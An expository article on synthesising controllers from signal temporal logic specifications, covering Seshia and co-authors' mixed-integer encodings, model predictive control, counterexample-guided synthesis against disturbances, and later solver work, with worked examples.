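# Sanjit Seshia and co-authors on controller synthesis from signal temporal logic

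## Why derive a controller from a formal specification?

A controller is the part of a machine that determines what the machine does next, such as how much warm air a ventilation system blows into a room or how hard a car brakes. Engineers usually design a controller by hand and then test it against a list of requirements. In controller synthesis, they write the requirements in a formal language, and an algorithm computes the control inputs from this formal specification and a mathematical model of the machine.

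Two papers showed how to do this for requirements with time limits, such as "the temperature is back above 20 degrees within ten minutes". *Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2014) translates such requirements into an optimisation problem that a computer solves again at every control step. *Reactive Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) extends the method to disturbances, including adversarial ones. Disturbances are inputs that the controller does not choose, such as the outdoor temperature or another car's acceleration.

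Vasumathi Raman and Richard Murray of the California Institute of Technology wrote the 2014 paper with Alexandre Donzé, Mehdi Maasoumy, Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Sanjit Seshia of the University of California, Berkeley. Raman, Donzé, Murray and Seshia wrote the 2015 paper with Dorsa Sadigh, also of Berkeley. Seshia works in formal methods, the rigorous specification, design and verification of systems. His name comes last on both papers, but neither lists individual contributions, so the claims belong to the group. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2017), by the same six people as the 2014 paper, extends that paper with proofs and a fuller account of their reasons.

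### The trouble with designing first and testing later

By 2014, researchers had already computed controllers for robots and aircraft power systems from specifications in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing what happens over time. Those controllers were discrete, meaning they switched between a finite number of modes, and their requirements mostly concerned the order of events, as in "the door closes before the lift moves". Many physical systems also need limits on the time between events. Raman and colleagues wrote in 2014 that simulation and testing were still the method of choice for these systems.

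A test covers only the runs that somebody thought to try. Checking every possible run would close that gap, but for physical systems with timing constraints, exact exhaustive verification is undecidable in general, which means no algorithm can take any such system and any requirement and always return the right answer. In 2017 Raman and colleagues extended that statement to synthesis, and they solve a restricted problem instead. They sample time at fixed intervals, plan over a finite number of samples, and admit only requirements built from linear inequalities, for machines whose models fit the same kind of optimisation problem. This restricted problem is still hard to compute, but a solver can settle it. The guarantee holds only for the sampled model, and they leave the relation between samples and continuous time outside their scope.

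Their other complaint is that encoding requirements by hand is laborious. In 2013 Maasoumy, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and others had controlled an aircraft's electrical loads by writing timed requirements out by hand as equations and inequalities, then optimising subject to them. Those two are among the 2014 paper's six authors, and the paper describes the hand method as "cumbersome and problem-specific". If a requirement changes from "within ten minutes" to "within five minutes, unless the door is open", somebody has to rework the inequalities. If they make a mistake, the optimiser will satisfy the wrong requirement. Automatic translation removes that source of error, though it can't correct a requirement that was wrong to begin with.

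By 2017 Seshia and his co-authors had also pointed to the difficulty of combining layers of control. In a complex machine, a supervisory controller makes the high-level decisions, with simpler control laws beneath it. Engineers mostly design these layers in isolation and combine them ad hoc, and the interactions get harder to reason about as the system grows.

This argument is based on principle. In their 2014 and 2015 papers, Seshia and his co-authors did not report any hours saved or faults avoided compared with a controller an engineer had built by hand.

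### Verification and synthesis

Verification starts from a finished design. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verifier that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and checks whether the system satisfies the property in that environment. If it doesn't, the verifier usually supplies a counterexample, a run on which the property fails. The engineer then repairs the design and verifies it again.

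A synthesis algorithm starts without a controller. It takes the model of the machine, the assumptions about the environment and the property, and must produce control inputs that make the property true. In slides from 2021, Seshia described specification as what the system must or must not do, verification as why it meets the specification (or doesn't), and synthesis as how it meets it. He also called synthesis "correct-by-construction design".

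A controller is "correct by construction" if the method used to build it guarantees the required property, so no separate proof is needed. Raman and colleagues used the phrase in 2017 for the earlier discrete controllers. Correctness is always relative to the model and the specification, so if the specification requires only that a room stay above 20 degrees, a controller that heats it to 45 degrees still counts as correct.

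### Signal temporal logic

All three papers use signal temporal logic (STL) as their specification language. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced STL in 2004 for monitoring, in which a program checks whether a recorded signal, such as a voltage or a temperature over time, met its specification. Raman and colleagues instead use STL to find inputs that will produce a signal that meets the specification.

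The smallest part of an STL formula is a predicate, which is an inequality on the signal. For example, "the temperature is above 20" becomes T − 20 > 0. In general, a predicate has the form μ(x) > 0, where x is the system's state and μ is a function of it. Larger formulas combine predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and with three temporal operators that carry a time interval [a,b], counted from the present moment. "Always" requires a condition to be true at every time in the interval, and "eventually" requires it to be true at some time in the interval. "Until" requires one condition to stay true up to the moment another becomes true.

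Every formula has two readings. The Boolean reading is simply whether it is true. The other is its robustness, written ρ, a number for the margin by which the signal satisfies the formula (positive) or violates it (negative). The rules for both are recursive, so the value of a formula follows from the values of its parts:

| Formula | True at time t when | Robustness at time t |
| --- | --- | --- |
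| predicate μ | μ(x(t)) > 0 | μ(x(t)) |
| not μ | μ(x(t)) > 0 is false | −μ(x(t)) |
| φ and ψ | both are true at t | the smaller of ρ(φ,t) and ρ(ψ,t) |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true at t | the larger of ρ(φ,t) and ρ(ψ,t) |
| always[a,b] φ | φ is true at every time from t+a to t+b | the minimum of ρ(φ,t′) over those times |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ is true at some time from t+a to t+b | the maximum of ρ(φ,t′) over those times |
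| φ until[a,b] ψ | ψ is true at some t′ from t+a to t+b, and φ at every time from t to t′ | the maximum, over t′ from t+a to t+b, of the smaller of ρ(ψ,t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ,t″) for t″ from t to t′ |

For the formula "always above 20" and the readings 21, 20.5 and 22, the margins are 1, 0.5 and 2. "Always" takes the minimum, so the robustness is 0.5. The formula would stay true if every reading dropped by less than half a degree. "Eventually above 20" has robustness 2 on the same readings. If the middle reading had been 19.7, the robustness of "always above 20" would have been −0.3.

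As an example of "until", suppose the pressure in a tank must stay below 14 until the water level rises above 5, which must happen within two time steps. At steps 0, 1 and 2, the pressures are 10, 11 and 13, with margins 4, 3 and 1, and the levels are 3, 4 and 7, with margins −2, −1 and 2. The score for meeting the level requirement at a given step is the smaller of that step's level margin and the worst pressure margin so far. The scores for the three steps are therefore −2, −1 and 1. The robustness is the largest of these, 1, which is positive, so the signal satisfies the formula.

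The tank example also shows a weakness of the measure. The final 1 is a margin of pressure, but it was computed by comparing pressures with water levels as though they shared a unit. Restating the level in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies its margin by ten, which can change the robustness of the whole formula without changing whether it is true. In 2015, Raman and colleagues interpreted robustness as a distance from the set of signals that satisfy or violate the formula, but they measured that distance in terms of the functions μ, so whoever writes the predicates still chooses the scale. And since "always" counts only the worst moment, a signal that touches the limit once gets the same score as one that touches it all day.

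At exactly 20 degrees, "not above 20" is true but its robustness is zero, so a true formula doesn't always have positive robustness. In 2014 and 2015 the authors stated that truth and positive robustness are equivalent. In 2017 Raman and colleagues defined robustness by the weaker condition that a positive value implies truth, which is the implication a controller needs.

The bound of a formula is a length of signal that is always enough to decide whether the formula is true. It is the largest sum of the upper time limits of operators nested inside one another. For example, always[0,10] eventually[1,6] φ requires that from every moment in the next 10 time units, φ comes true between 1 and 6 units later. The last moment to check is 10, and checking it may require looking ahead another 6 units, so the bound is 16. A shorter signal is sometimes enough, since a violation can show up early. The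 bound determines how far ahead the controller must plan, and nesting increases it. With a sample every half unit, a bound of 16 units means 32 steps. An "always" with no upper time limit has no bound and needs separate treatment.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which is older and simpler than STL, has "always", "eventually" and "until" but no way to specify durations. Once time comes in samples, one can rewrite "within 3 seconds" as "at one of the next 30 steps", and Raman and colleagues concede that STL over sampled signals is formally equivalent to LTL. They keep STL because its formulas refer to seconds or hours, so the specification doesn't change when the sampling interval does. Robustness is a stronger reason to use STL than this convenience, because plain LTL formulas can only be true or false.

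### Planning ahead, one step at a time

Model predictive control (MPC), also called receding horizon control, is an established way to run a controller on a computer. At time t, the controller measures the state of the machine and computes the best sequence of inputs over a finite horizon, from t to t + H. It applies only the first input, then measures again and replans from the new state. The resulting inputs are not guaranteed to be the best overall, but MPC tends to do well in practice, and replanning corrects for disturbances and errors in the model. It is popular in industry because it can handle constraints, such as a valve that cannot open beyond 100 per cent. Raman and colleagues add the formal specification to the planning problem as another set of constraints.

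The constraints must have a form that a solver accepts, and Seshia and his co-authors chose the mixed-integer linear program (MILP). This is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. These variables express choices. If a heater is either off or running between 2 and 5 kilowatts, one can write 2z ≤ u ≤ 5z, where u is the power in kilowatts and z is 0 when the heater is off and 1 when it is on. Formulas contain many such choices, since "eventually" leaves open when something happens. Solving MILPs is NP-hard, and no known method is fast on every instance. Twenty 0-or-1 variables allow about a million combinations. Commercial solvers rule out most of them without checking each one, usually quickly, but not always.

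### What existed before, and what the authors added

Earlier work on synthesis from temporal logic took two main approaches. In the first, researchers divided the machine's continuous state space into a finite number of cells, a step known as abstraction, and then searched for a strategy over those cells. Ding, Lazar and Belta handled all of LTL this way, but they had to build both the abstraction and an automaton (a finite machine that tracks progress through the formula). Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray, who also co-wrote the STL papers, combined abstraction with receding horizon control. Their controllers could handle an adversarial environment, but only for a restricted class of LTL formulas. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each variable into ten intervals gives a hundred cells for two variables and a million for six. According to Raman and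 colleagues, such methods typically cannot handle more than two or three continuous variables.

The second camp worked without the map. It followed bounded model checking, a technique from hardware and software verification that writes "there is a run of length N with this property" as a set of constraints and gives them to a solver. Karaman, Sanfelice and Frazzoli; Kwon and Agha; and later Wolff, Topcu and Murray wrote LTL specifications for continuous systems as mixed-integer constraints. LTL can express the order of events but not the real time between them. Karaman and Frazzoli had also treated a timed logic, but only a fragment without nested temporal operators, which excludes a formula like always[0,10] eventually[1,6] φ.

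In 2014 Raman and colleagues claimed to be the first to take this approach to synthesis for full STL, including nested formulas, although the predicates must be linear. They offered two automatic translations. The Boolean encoding records only whether each part of the formula is true, while the robustness encoding also computes the margin. They wrote that converting the formula to LTL and using existing encodings could achieve the same effect as the Boolean encoding, but that the robustness encoding has no natural counterpart in LTL. Most of the novelty is in the robustness encoding, which lets the solver search for the plan that satisfies the specification by the widest margin.

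Until 2015, methods that used mixed-integer constraints assumed a deterministic environment, though some abstraction-based methods could already handle an adversarial one. That year, Raman and colleagues extended the mixed-integer approach to adversarial environments, using a loop that proposes a plan, searches for a disturbance that defeats it, and plans again to account for that disturbance.

Neither the 2014 nor the 2015 paper discusses AI safety. Seshia took up AI systems separately, from 2016 on. With Sadigh and Sastry, he listed correct-by-construction design among five challenges for AI systems with provable assurances. Seshia and colleagues gave reactive synthesis from temporal logic, the family to which the 2015 method belongs, as an example of building the guarantee into the algorithm, but did not suggest that it could be applied to AI systems unchanged. It may be impossible to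 write a formula for recognising a pedestrian, so they proposed specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, such as its minimum distance from any object. They also noted that no theory yet existed for composing systems out of learned and ordinary parts. In an undated talk, *Towards Verified AI-Based Autonomy*, Seshia argued for a new generation of design tools, rooted in formal methods, to make high-assurance autonomy routine. He and sixteen co-authors wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which defined a family of approaches to AI safety under that name, and he spoke at the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit (2025) in San Francisco. Later that year he gave a conference keynote partly about how AI can help with formal methods for system design. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) emphasises checking more than construction, arguing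 that an AI system should deliver, with each result, a certificate that others can verify.

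## How does a formula become an optimisation problem?

A mixed-integer solver accepts only linear inequalities, so every "and", "or" and "eventually" in the formula has to be rewritten as linear inequalities. Raman and colleagues do this recursively. They give each part of the formula a variable at each time step, then add constraints that link this variable to the variables for the smaller parts within that part. The variable holds a truth value in the Boolean encoding and a margin in the robustness encoding. Further constraints describe how each state of the machine follows from the previous state and the input.

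For example, a point on a line starts at x(0) = 0 and moves by x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with the input u between −1 and 1. The specification is "eventually within steps 1 to 3, x exceeds 2", and its only predicate is x − 2 > 0. Since x rises by at most 1 per step, it can't exceed 2 before step 3.

### The Boolean encoding

For each predicate μ and each time t, Raman and colleagues introduce a variable z that must be 0 or 1, and two inequalities:

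- μ(x(t)) ≤ M·z − ε
- −μ(x(t)) ≤ M·(1 − z) − ε

Here M is a number too large for μ to reach, and ε is a very small one. The pair reduces to μ ≥ ε if z = 1 and to μ ≤ −ε if z = 0. This device, called a "big-M" constraint, lets a 0/1 variable switch an inequality on and off, and it is the reason the predicates must be linear.

The encoding excludes any μ strictly between −ε and ε, whichever value z takes. It leaves this gap because a predicate requires μ to be strictly above zero, and solvers for these programs can't distinguish "<" from "≤", as Jouve-Genty, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *STLts-Div*. Without ε, μ = 0 would fit both z = 0 and z = 1, so the solver could count a false predicate as true.

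The connectives need only ordinary linear constraints:

- "Not φ" is z = 1 − z(φ).
- "And" over m parts is z ≤ zᵢ for every part, together with z ≥ 1 − m + (z₁ + … + zₘ). A single false part forces z to 0, and if all the parts are true, z must be 1.
- "Or" is z ≥ zᵢ for every part, together with z ≤ z₁ + … + zₘ.

Only the predicates need binary variables. The new variables can be continuous between 0 and 1, because the constraints force them to 0 or 1 once each predicate variable is 0 or 1.

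When time is sampled, "always[a,b]" is an "and" across the steps from t+a to t+b, and "eventually[a,b]" is an "or" across the same steps. Raman and colleagues rewrite "φ until[a,b] ψ" as three requirements joined by "and": φ is true from now until a, ψ is true at some time between a and b, and from a onwards φ stays true until ψ is true, with no time limit. They unroll the last requirement one step at a time, so it is true at t if ψ is true at t, or if φ is true at t and the requirement is true at t+1.

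The constraints so far only define what the variables mean. One last constraint, z = 1 for the whole formula at time 0, requires the specification to hold. Any solution then contains inputs that make the formula true on the model, and the solver searches among such inputs for those that minimise the objective function.

In the example, let M = 10 and ε = 0.01. Setting z₁ = 1 would require x(1) ≥ 2.01, and setting z₂ = 1 would require x(2) ≥ 2.01. Neither is reachable, so z₃ must be 1 and x(3) must be at least 2.01. If the objective is to minimise the total effort |u(0)| + |u(1)| + |u(2)|, the optimal plans end at exactly x(3) = 2.01, for instance with three inputs of 0.67. A push of only 0.01 the wrong way would then break the specification.

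For formulas with no time limit, Raman and colleagues look for a run whose last state equals an earlier one, so that the stretch in between can repeat forever. Marking where the loop begins takes N more 0/1 variables for a horizon of N steps. The method is conservative because a machine with continuous states might satisfy the formula forever without returning exactly to an earlier state, and the solver would miss that plan.

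### The robustness encoding

Here each predicate gets a continuous variable r, set equal to μ(x(t)), and needs no 0/1 variable. The difficulty moves to the connectives, because robustness is built from minimums and maximums, which aren't linear. Raman and colleagues add a 0/1 selector pᵢ for each part and require exactly one selector to be 1. For a minimum, the constraints are:

- r ≤ rᵢ for every part
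- rᵢ − M·(1 − pᵢ) ≤ r ≤ rᵢ + M·(1 − pᵢ) for every part

The big-M pair forces r to equal the margin of the selected part. Since r also cannot exceed any margin, the selected margin must be the smallest. For a maximum, r ≥ rᵢ replaces r ≤ rᵢ. The final constraint is now r > 0 for the whole formula at time 0, and the solver can also maximise that r.

In the example, the maximum comes from pushing as hard as possible at every step. The positions are 1, 2 and 3, the margins are −1, 0 and 1, and the selector for step 3 picks the 1. The plan takes an effort of 3 instead of 2.01, and its position at step 3 can drop by almost a full unit before it fails. The Boolean encoding would reject this plan because the point is at exactly x = 2 at step 2, inside the excluded band, even though step 3 is enough to satisfy the formula.

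The margin also lets an engineer accept a small violation. Suppose the input were limited to 0.6, so that x could reach only 1.8. The Boolean program would then be infeasible and return no plan. With the robustness encoding, the engineer can relax r > 0 to, say, r > −0.25. Maximising r then gives the plan that ends at 1.8, with a margin of −0.2. A controller has to output something at every step, so a plan that misses the requirement by a known amount is often more useful than no plan.

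The cost lies in the number of 0/1 variables. For a horizon of N steps, Raman and colleagues give these orders of growth:

| | 0/1 variables | Continuous variables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boolean encoding | N × number of predicates | N × number of operators |
| Robustness encoding | N × number of operators | N × number of predicates |

These counts treat the length of each time window as a constant, which understates the size of the robustness encoding. An "eventually" over five steps needs five selectors each time it is evaluated. For "always over 21 steps, eventually within the next 5 samples", the Boolean encoding needs 25 predicate variables, one for each step the formula covers. The robustness encoding needs 126 selectors, 21 × 5 for the inner operator and 21 for the outer one. Raman and colleagues add that putting robustness into the cost makes the objective non-convex and so harder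 to optimise.

### A thousandfold gap

In 2014 Raman and colleagues compared the encodings on four formulas, looking in each case for the smallest signal that satisfied the formula. With the robustness encoding, the signal also had to reach a margin of 0.1. The controlled system's three-dimensional state equalled its input, so the computation times reflect the formulas alone. The horizon was 30 samples, 0.025 seconds apart. They ran the tests on a laptop with Gurobi, a commercial solver.

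| Formula | Constraints, Boolean | Constraints, robustness | Solver time, Boolean (s) | Solver time, robustness (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always[0,0.1] x₁ > 0.1 | 154 | 488 | 0.0070 | 0.0085 |
| always[0,0.1] x₁ > 0.1, and always[0,0.1] x₂ < −0.5 | 364 | 897 | 0.0115 | 0.0229 |
| always[0,0.5] eventually[0,0.1] x₁ > 0.1 | 244 | 1,282 | 0.0064 | 0.1356 |
| eventually[0,0.2] (x₁ > 0.1, and eventually[0,0.1] x₂ > 0.1, and eventually[0,0.1] x₃ > 0.1) | 574 | 1,330 | 0.2167 | 238.6 |

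The choice of encoding hardly mattered for the first three formulas. Writing out the program took two or three seconds, and solving it took a fraction of a second. For the fourth, the robustness encoding had 2.3 times as many constraints and took about 1,100 times as long to solve. The solver took four minutes to plan three quarters of a second.

Size can't explain the slow case, since the third formula produced almost as many constraints and took 0.14 seconds. Raman and colleagues wrote that the reason was "hard to pinpoint without a more thorough investigation", adding only that solvers' heuristics are bound to fail on some instances. Their 2017 paper repeats both the table and the sentence. I think this is the most worrying result in the paper for anyone who wants to run the method on a real machine, because the slow case can't be predicted from the formula's length.

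*BluSTL* (Donzé and Raman, 2015) turned the method into a MATLAB toolbox. The user supplies a linear model, limits on the inputs, a function to minimise and the formula as a line of text. In the tutorial, the formula requires the output to come within 0.1 of an outside signal in at most one second and stay there for half a second. The toolbox builds the mixed-integer program once, leaving the initial state and the disturbance to fill in later. Building the program takes seconds to minutes but can happen before the machine starts, and solving it often takes less than a second. The first version handled only fixed linear models. It accepted formulas without a time limit only if they had the form "always φ", where φ has a bound shorter than the planning horizon.

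### Formulas that need no integer variables

Some specifications avoid the hard part altogether. In 2017 Raman and colleagues proved a theorem about formulas that contain only linear predicates, their negations, "and" and "always". If the planning problem is convex without the formula, it stays convex with it. (In a convex problem, any point on the straight line between two permitted solutions is also permitted, so there are no separate regions to search.)

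The proof builds up the formula piece by piece. The plans that satisfy a linear predicate lie on one side of a flat boundary, and those that satisfy its negation lie on the other. Both sides are convex. Joining formulas with "and" leaves the overlap of their sets, which is convex if the sets are, and "always" is a long "and" over time steps. So one can write the inequalities directly, without any 0/1 variables. If the cost and the model are linear too, the result is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

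"Keep the room between 20 and 24 degrees all day" belongs to this fragment. "Stay out of that box" doesn't, because a robot outside a box is left of it, right of it, above it or below it, and each "or" splits the permitted plans into separate regions. The loop variables for formulas without time limits are also 0/1 variables, which violates the theorem's premise, so in practice the theorem covers only formulas with time limits.

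### Fewer variables or tighter relaxations

Solvers search by branch-and-bound. They fix some of the 0/1 variables, let the others take any value between 0 and 1, and solve this easier "relaxed" problem. Its minimum is a lower bound on the objective value of any solution in that branch. If the bound is worse than the value of a known solution, the solver discards the branch.

Big-M constraints can make the bound nearly useless. In the example, if every input is zero, x never moves, and setting z₁, z₂ and z₃ to one third each satisfies all the Boolean constraints. The relaxed problem has a minimum of 0, while the true minimum is 2.01. The solver has no useful bound until it starts fixing variables.

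In *A More Scalable Mixed-Integer Encoding for Metric Temporal Logic*, Kurtz and Lin (2021) used more variables to get better bounds. They worked with a robot on a grid and a timed logic closely related to STL, and assigned a 0/1 variable to each possible move rather than to each cell. On one task, this raised the number of variables from 1,600 to 11,760 but cut the time from 12.7 seconds to 0.47. On a larger task, the time fell from 1 hour 25 minutes to 26 seconds. This may help explain why the fourth formula of 2014 was slow, though nobody has tested this.

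A year later, Kurtz and Lin (2022) took the opposite approach in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*. They use 0/1 variables only for choices and number the options in binary, so n options need about log₂(n+1) variables. The three possible steps in the example need two. "And" needs none, because the constraints can require every part's margin to be above a common lower bound. On a task with two alternative targets and a horizon of 50 steps, the number of 0/1 variables fell from 2,616 to 166 and the solve time from 749 seconds to 13.3. At 25 steps, the standard encoding was often faster. On a task with five groups of targets, it took 3.36 seconds and theirs took 16.8. Kurtz and Lin suspect that Gurobi's preprocessing exploits the extra variables. With preprocessing off, the standard encoding took over an hour on one task, while theirs took about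 a minute.

So neither the number of variables nor the number of constraints predicts the solving time, and long horizons remain difficult. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Time Interval Decomposition* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) splits the formula into consecutive time intervals and plans for one at a time, adding a constraint at each join so that the next interval stays feasible. To do this, it excludes formulas with nested temporal operators.

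### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

Mixed-integer programming is still the standard method when a plan must be provably correct and the search must find a plan if one exists. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) credits the big-M translation to the 2014 paper and gives the growth in 0/1 variables as the translation's main drawback. Recent work tries to avoid those variables.

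In 2025 Han, Verhagen and Tumova replaced each choice with continuous weights that add up to 1, with no approximation error. Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani (2026), in *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants*, showed that the weights still encode the choice. Their example has a reachable goal on the left and an unreachable one on the right. If a solver that improves its plan in small steps starts too far right, it can move toward the unreachable goal and get stuck.

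Their own method lists the alternatives explicitly. "Eventually within steps 1 to 3, x exceeds 2" becomes three candidates: x exceeds 2 at step 1, at step 2, or at step 3. The method ranks the candidates using a rough first plan, and the solver then tries them in order, each as a problem with no choices left. A bad ranking slows the search but never removes a candidate. They tested the method on three to eight robots with nonlinear motion, against a mixed-integer version of the same task in SCIP, an open-source solver. Where SCIP succeeded, it took 8 to 86 times as long on average. With eight robots, the new method needed 134.5 seconds, while SCIP found a plan in only one of ten runs within 10,000 seconds. However, the new method has a weaker guarantee, because it is sure to find a plan only if the underlying solver never misses a feasible candidate, and that plan may not be the best overall.

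Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, changed the type of solver instead. They used Z3, which handles logic and arithmetic together, so they could define the maximum r directly as a value at least as large as every margin and equal to one of them, without selectors or big-M constants. On random tasks for teams of robots moving between the nodes of a graph, Z3 was 50 to 96 per cent faster than SCIP, but Gurobi was faster overall. Of 720 tasks, Gurobi settled 695 before the time limit, Z3 679 and SCIP 471. Z3 did best with few robots and long horizons. When Smith and Leahy blocked a route that the plan used, replanning with Z3 mostly took less than half as long as the original planning, while both mixed-integer solvers had extreme outliers. They haven't yet extended the encoding to continuous motion.

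## How does the controller keep to the formula while it runs and disturbances act?

The controller replans at every step, so the inputs it applies come from many plans. These inputs can violate the formula even if every plan satisfies it. Raman and colleagues prevent this by including what has already happened in each new program.

### When the forecast is exact

For a formula with a time bound, the planning horizon must be at least as long as that bound. A shorter plan could end before it is clear whether the formula is true, and the solver could choose inputs that make the rest of the formula impossible to satisfy. When the solver plans again at step 1, the state and input from step 0 are fixed numbers, and the formula still counts time from step 0.

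The past must stay fixed, or the controller may never satisfy the formula. In the previous section's example, a point moves by at most 1 per step and must exceed 2 within steps 1 to 3 with the least effort. If the solver restarted the formula's clock at every step, the inputs 0.01, 1 and 1 would be an optimal first plan, and the controller would apply 0.01. From there, 0, 1 and 1 would be an optimal plan for the next three steps, so the controller would apply 0. The same plan would stay optimal at every later step, so the point would never get past 0.01, even though each plan is correct. With the past fixed, only two steps remain after the first, and both inputs must be 1.

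For "always φ", where φ has bound H, each program covers a window of 2H steps. The current input can affect whether φ is true from the current step or from any of the last H steps. So once the controller is under way, the first half of the window holds the last H inputs, which are fixed, and the second half holds the inputs still to be chosen. The window moves forward one step at a time. At the start there is no past, so the solver enforces φ from step 0 only, then adds one starting point per step until the window is full. Raman and colleagues say a similar approach works for "eventually φ" and "φ until ψ" without time limits, but they don't work it out.

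By their 2017 theorem, the applied inputs satisfy "always φ" if the solver finds a solution at every step and the forecast of the disturbances over the next 2H steps is exact. The proof uses the fact that whether φ is true from step t depends only on the inputs of the next H steps. By step t + H all of those inputs are fixed, and the programs that fixed them included the constraint that φ be true from t. If the forecast was exact, the real run matches the modelled one, so φ is true from t in the real run too.

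Solving the program at one step does not guarantee that the program at the next step has a solution. Suppose a car is at position 0 with speed 4, its speed can change by at most 1 per step, and it must always stay short of a wall at position 11. Each program checks the next two positions and minimises effort. At step 0 the car can coast to 4 and then to 8, so the solver does not brake. At step 1 the car is at position 4, still at speed 4. It will be at 8 at step 2 and, even with maximum braking, at 11 at step 3, so the program is infeasible. Braking from the start would have stopped the car at 10.

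A scheme is recursively feasible if a solution now guarantees a solution at every later step. Engineers often ensure this with a terminal constraint, which requires each plan to end in a state from which the controller can continue safely forever, such as a standstill short of the wall. Raman and colleagues instead rely on a sufficiently long horizon. They don't prove how long it must be, and the formula's bound doesn't determine this, since "stay short of the wall" has a bound of zero.

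### Planning against a list of disturbances

In 2015 Raman and colleagues no longer required an exact forecast. Their specifications have the form φₑ ⇒ φₛ, which means that if the environment satisfies the assumptions φₑ, the system must meet the guarantees φₛ. The assumptions concern only the disturbances, and the guarantees only the states and inputs. Both are STL formulas, so an assumption can be a plain range, such as "the outdoor temperature stays within 3 degrees of the forecast", or involve timing, such as "every gust ends within five seconds".

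The specification is an implication, so it is true whenever its first half, the assumptions, is false. If the temperature leaves the assumed range, even a controller that does nothing satisfies the specification. Wider assumptions cover more disturbances but make it harder to find a plan, and the engineer has to choose how wide to make them before the synthesis starts.

The task is then to find one sequence of inputs that works against every disturbance sequence φₑ allows. There are usually infinitely many of those, so the solver can't include constraints for each. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) works with a short list instead:

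1. Find one disturbance sequence that satisfies φₑ and put it on the list.
2. Find inputs that satisfy φₛ against every sequence on the list, minimising the worst cost over the list. The program holds one copy of the model and the formula for each listed sequence, and all copies share the same inputs.
3. If no such inputs exist, stop and report "infeasible".
4. Otherwise, keep those inputs fixed and search all the disturbances φₑ allows for the one that gives the lowest robustness.
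5. If the lowest robustness is positive, no allowed disturbance can defeat the plan, so return it. If not, add that disturbance to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 4 uses the robustness encoding in reverse: the solver chooses the disturbance and makes the margin as small as it can.

The loop comes from program synthesis. In a talk in April 2015, Raman credited it to *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), which Seshia co-wrote with Armando Solar-Lezama, the lead author, and others. In sketching, a programmer leaves gaps in a program. The synthesiser fills them so that the program works on a list of test inputs, and a checker then looks for an input on which it fails. In the control version, the inputs to the machine replace the program, and the disturbances replace the test inputs.

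According to the 2015 theorem, any plan the loop returns satisfies the specification under every allowed disturbance. If the loop returns "infeasible", no single sequence of inputs can satisfy the specification under all of them. The guarantee does not cover the cost, because the solver minimises it only over the listed disturbances.

If the disturbance can take only finitely many values, the loop must stop. Each plan withstands every disturbance already listed, so each round adds a new one until none are left. That can take a long time, since three values over 24 steps allow about 280 billion sequences. With continuous disturbances the loop may never stop, and Raman's talk described the method as a "semi-decision procedure". In that case Raman and colleagues set a maximum number of rounds and declare the problem infeasible when the loop reaches it. This second kind of "infeasible" means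 only that the solver ran out of rounds.

At each step of the run, the controller repeats the whole loop, holding fixed the inputs already applied and the disturbances already observed. A second theorem extends the guarantee to "always φ" against all allowed disturbances. Its proof also requires every program along the way to have a solution.

The programs grow with the list of counterexamples, so Raman and colleagues also propose keeping only the newest one. A plan that passes step 5 is still safe, since that check covers all allowed disturbances. But the loop can now cycle without finding a good plan, even when one exists and the set of allowed disturbances is finite.

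### What "infeasible" rules out

A small example shows how much the theorem leaves open. Let x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with x(0) = 0 and each w(t) between −1 and 1, and require x(2) to lie strictly between −1.5 and 1.5. Then x(2) = u(0) + u(1) + w(0) + w(1), so a fixed plan affects x(2) only through the sum S of its two inputs.

The loop starts with w = (0, 0) and might choose S = 0. The disturbance (1, 1) then pushes x(2) to 2, which exceeds the limit by 0.5, so the loop adds this disturbance to its list. To withstand both disturbances, S must lie between −1.5 and −0.5. If the solver picks −1, the disturbance (−1, −1) takes x(2) to −3. Withstanding that disturbance requires S to be above 0.5, which is outside the previous range, so the loop reports "infeasible".

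Yet the problem is easy to solve with feedback. The controller can apply u(0) = 0, measure x(1), and apply u(1) = −x(1). This cancels the effect of the first disturbance, so x(2) = w(1), which always lies between −1 and 1. This rule is a feedback policy because the second input depends on the measured state. The loop searches only for open-loop plans, whose inputs are all fixed in advance, so an "infeasible" result rules out those plans but not feedback controllers.

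Replanning doesn't help here because the program at step 0 has no solution, so the controller never reaches step 1, where it would measure x(1) and choose u(1) afresh. Each program requires a plan that would work even without further measurements.

Raman and colleagues explain "infeasible" as the discovery of one disturbance that no input can withstand. The example is inconsistent with this explanation, but not with the theorem. The controller can easily withstand any of the three disturbances if it knows in advance which one will occur, but no single plan withstands all three. With the newest-counterexample shortcut, the loop would alternate between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) forever and never report a result. This can also happen when the limits are ±2.5, even though S = 0 would succeed. A solver that maximises the margin chooses S = −2 for (1, 1) and S = 2 for (−1, −1), and never tries S = 0.

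The 2015 paper considers only fixed sequences, but the loop could handle some feedback. Suppose the plan had the form u(1) = c + k·w(0), where the solver chooses c and k. The controller can compute w(0) from the measured x(1). For each listed disturbance, w(0) is a known number, so the constraints on c and k would stay linear, and k = −1 solves the example.

### Methods that always stop

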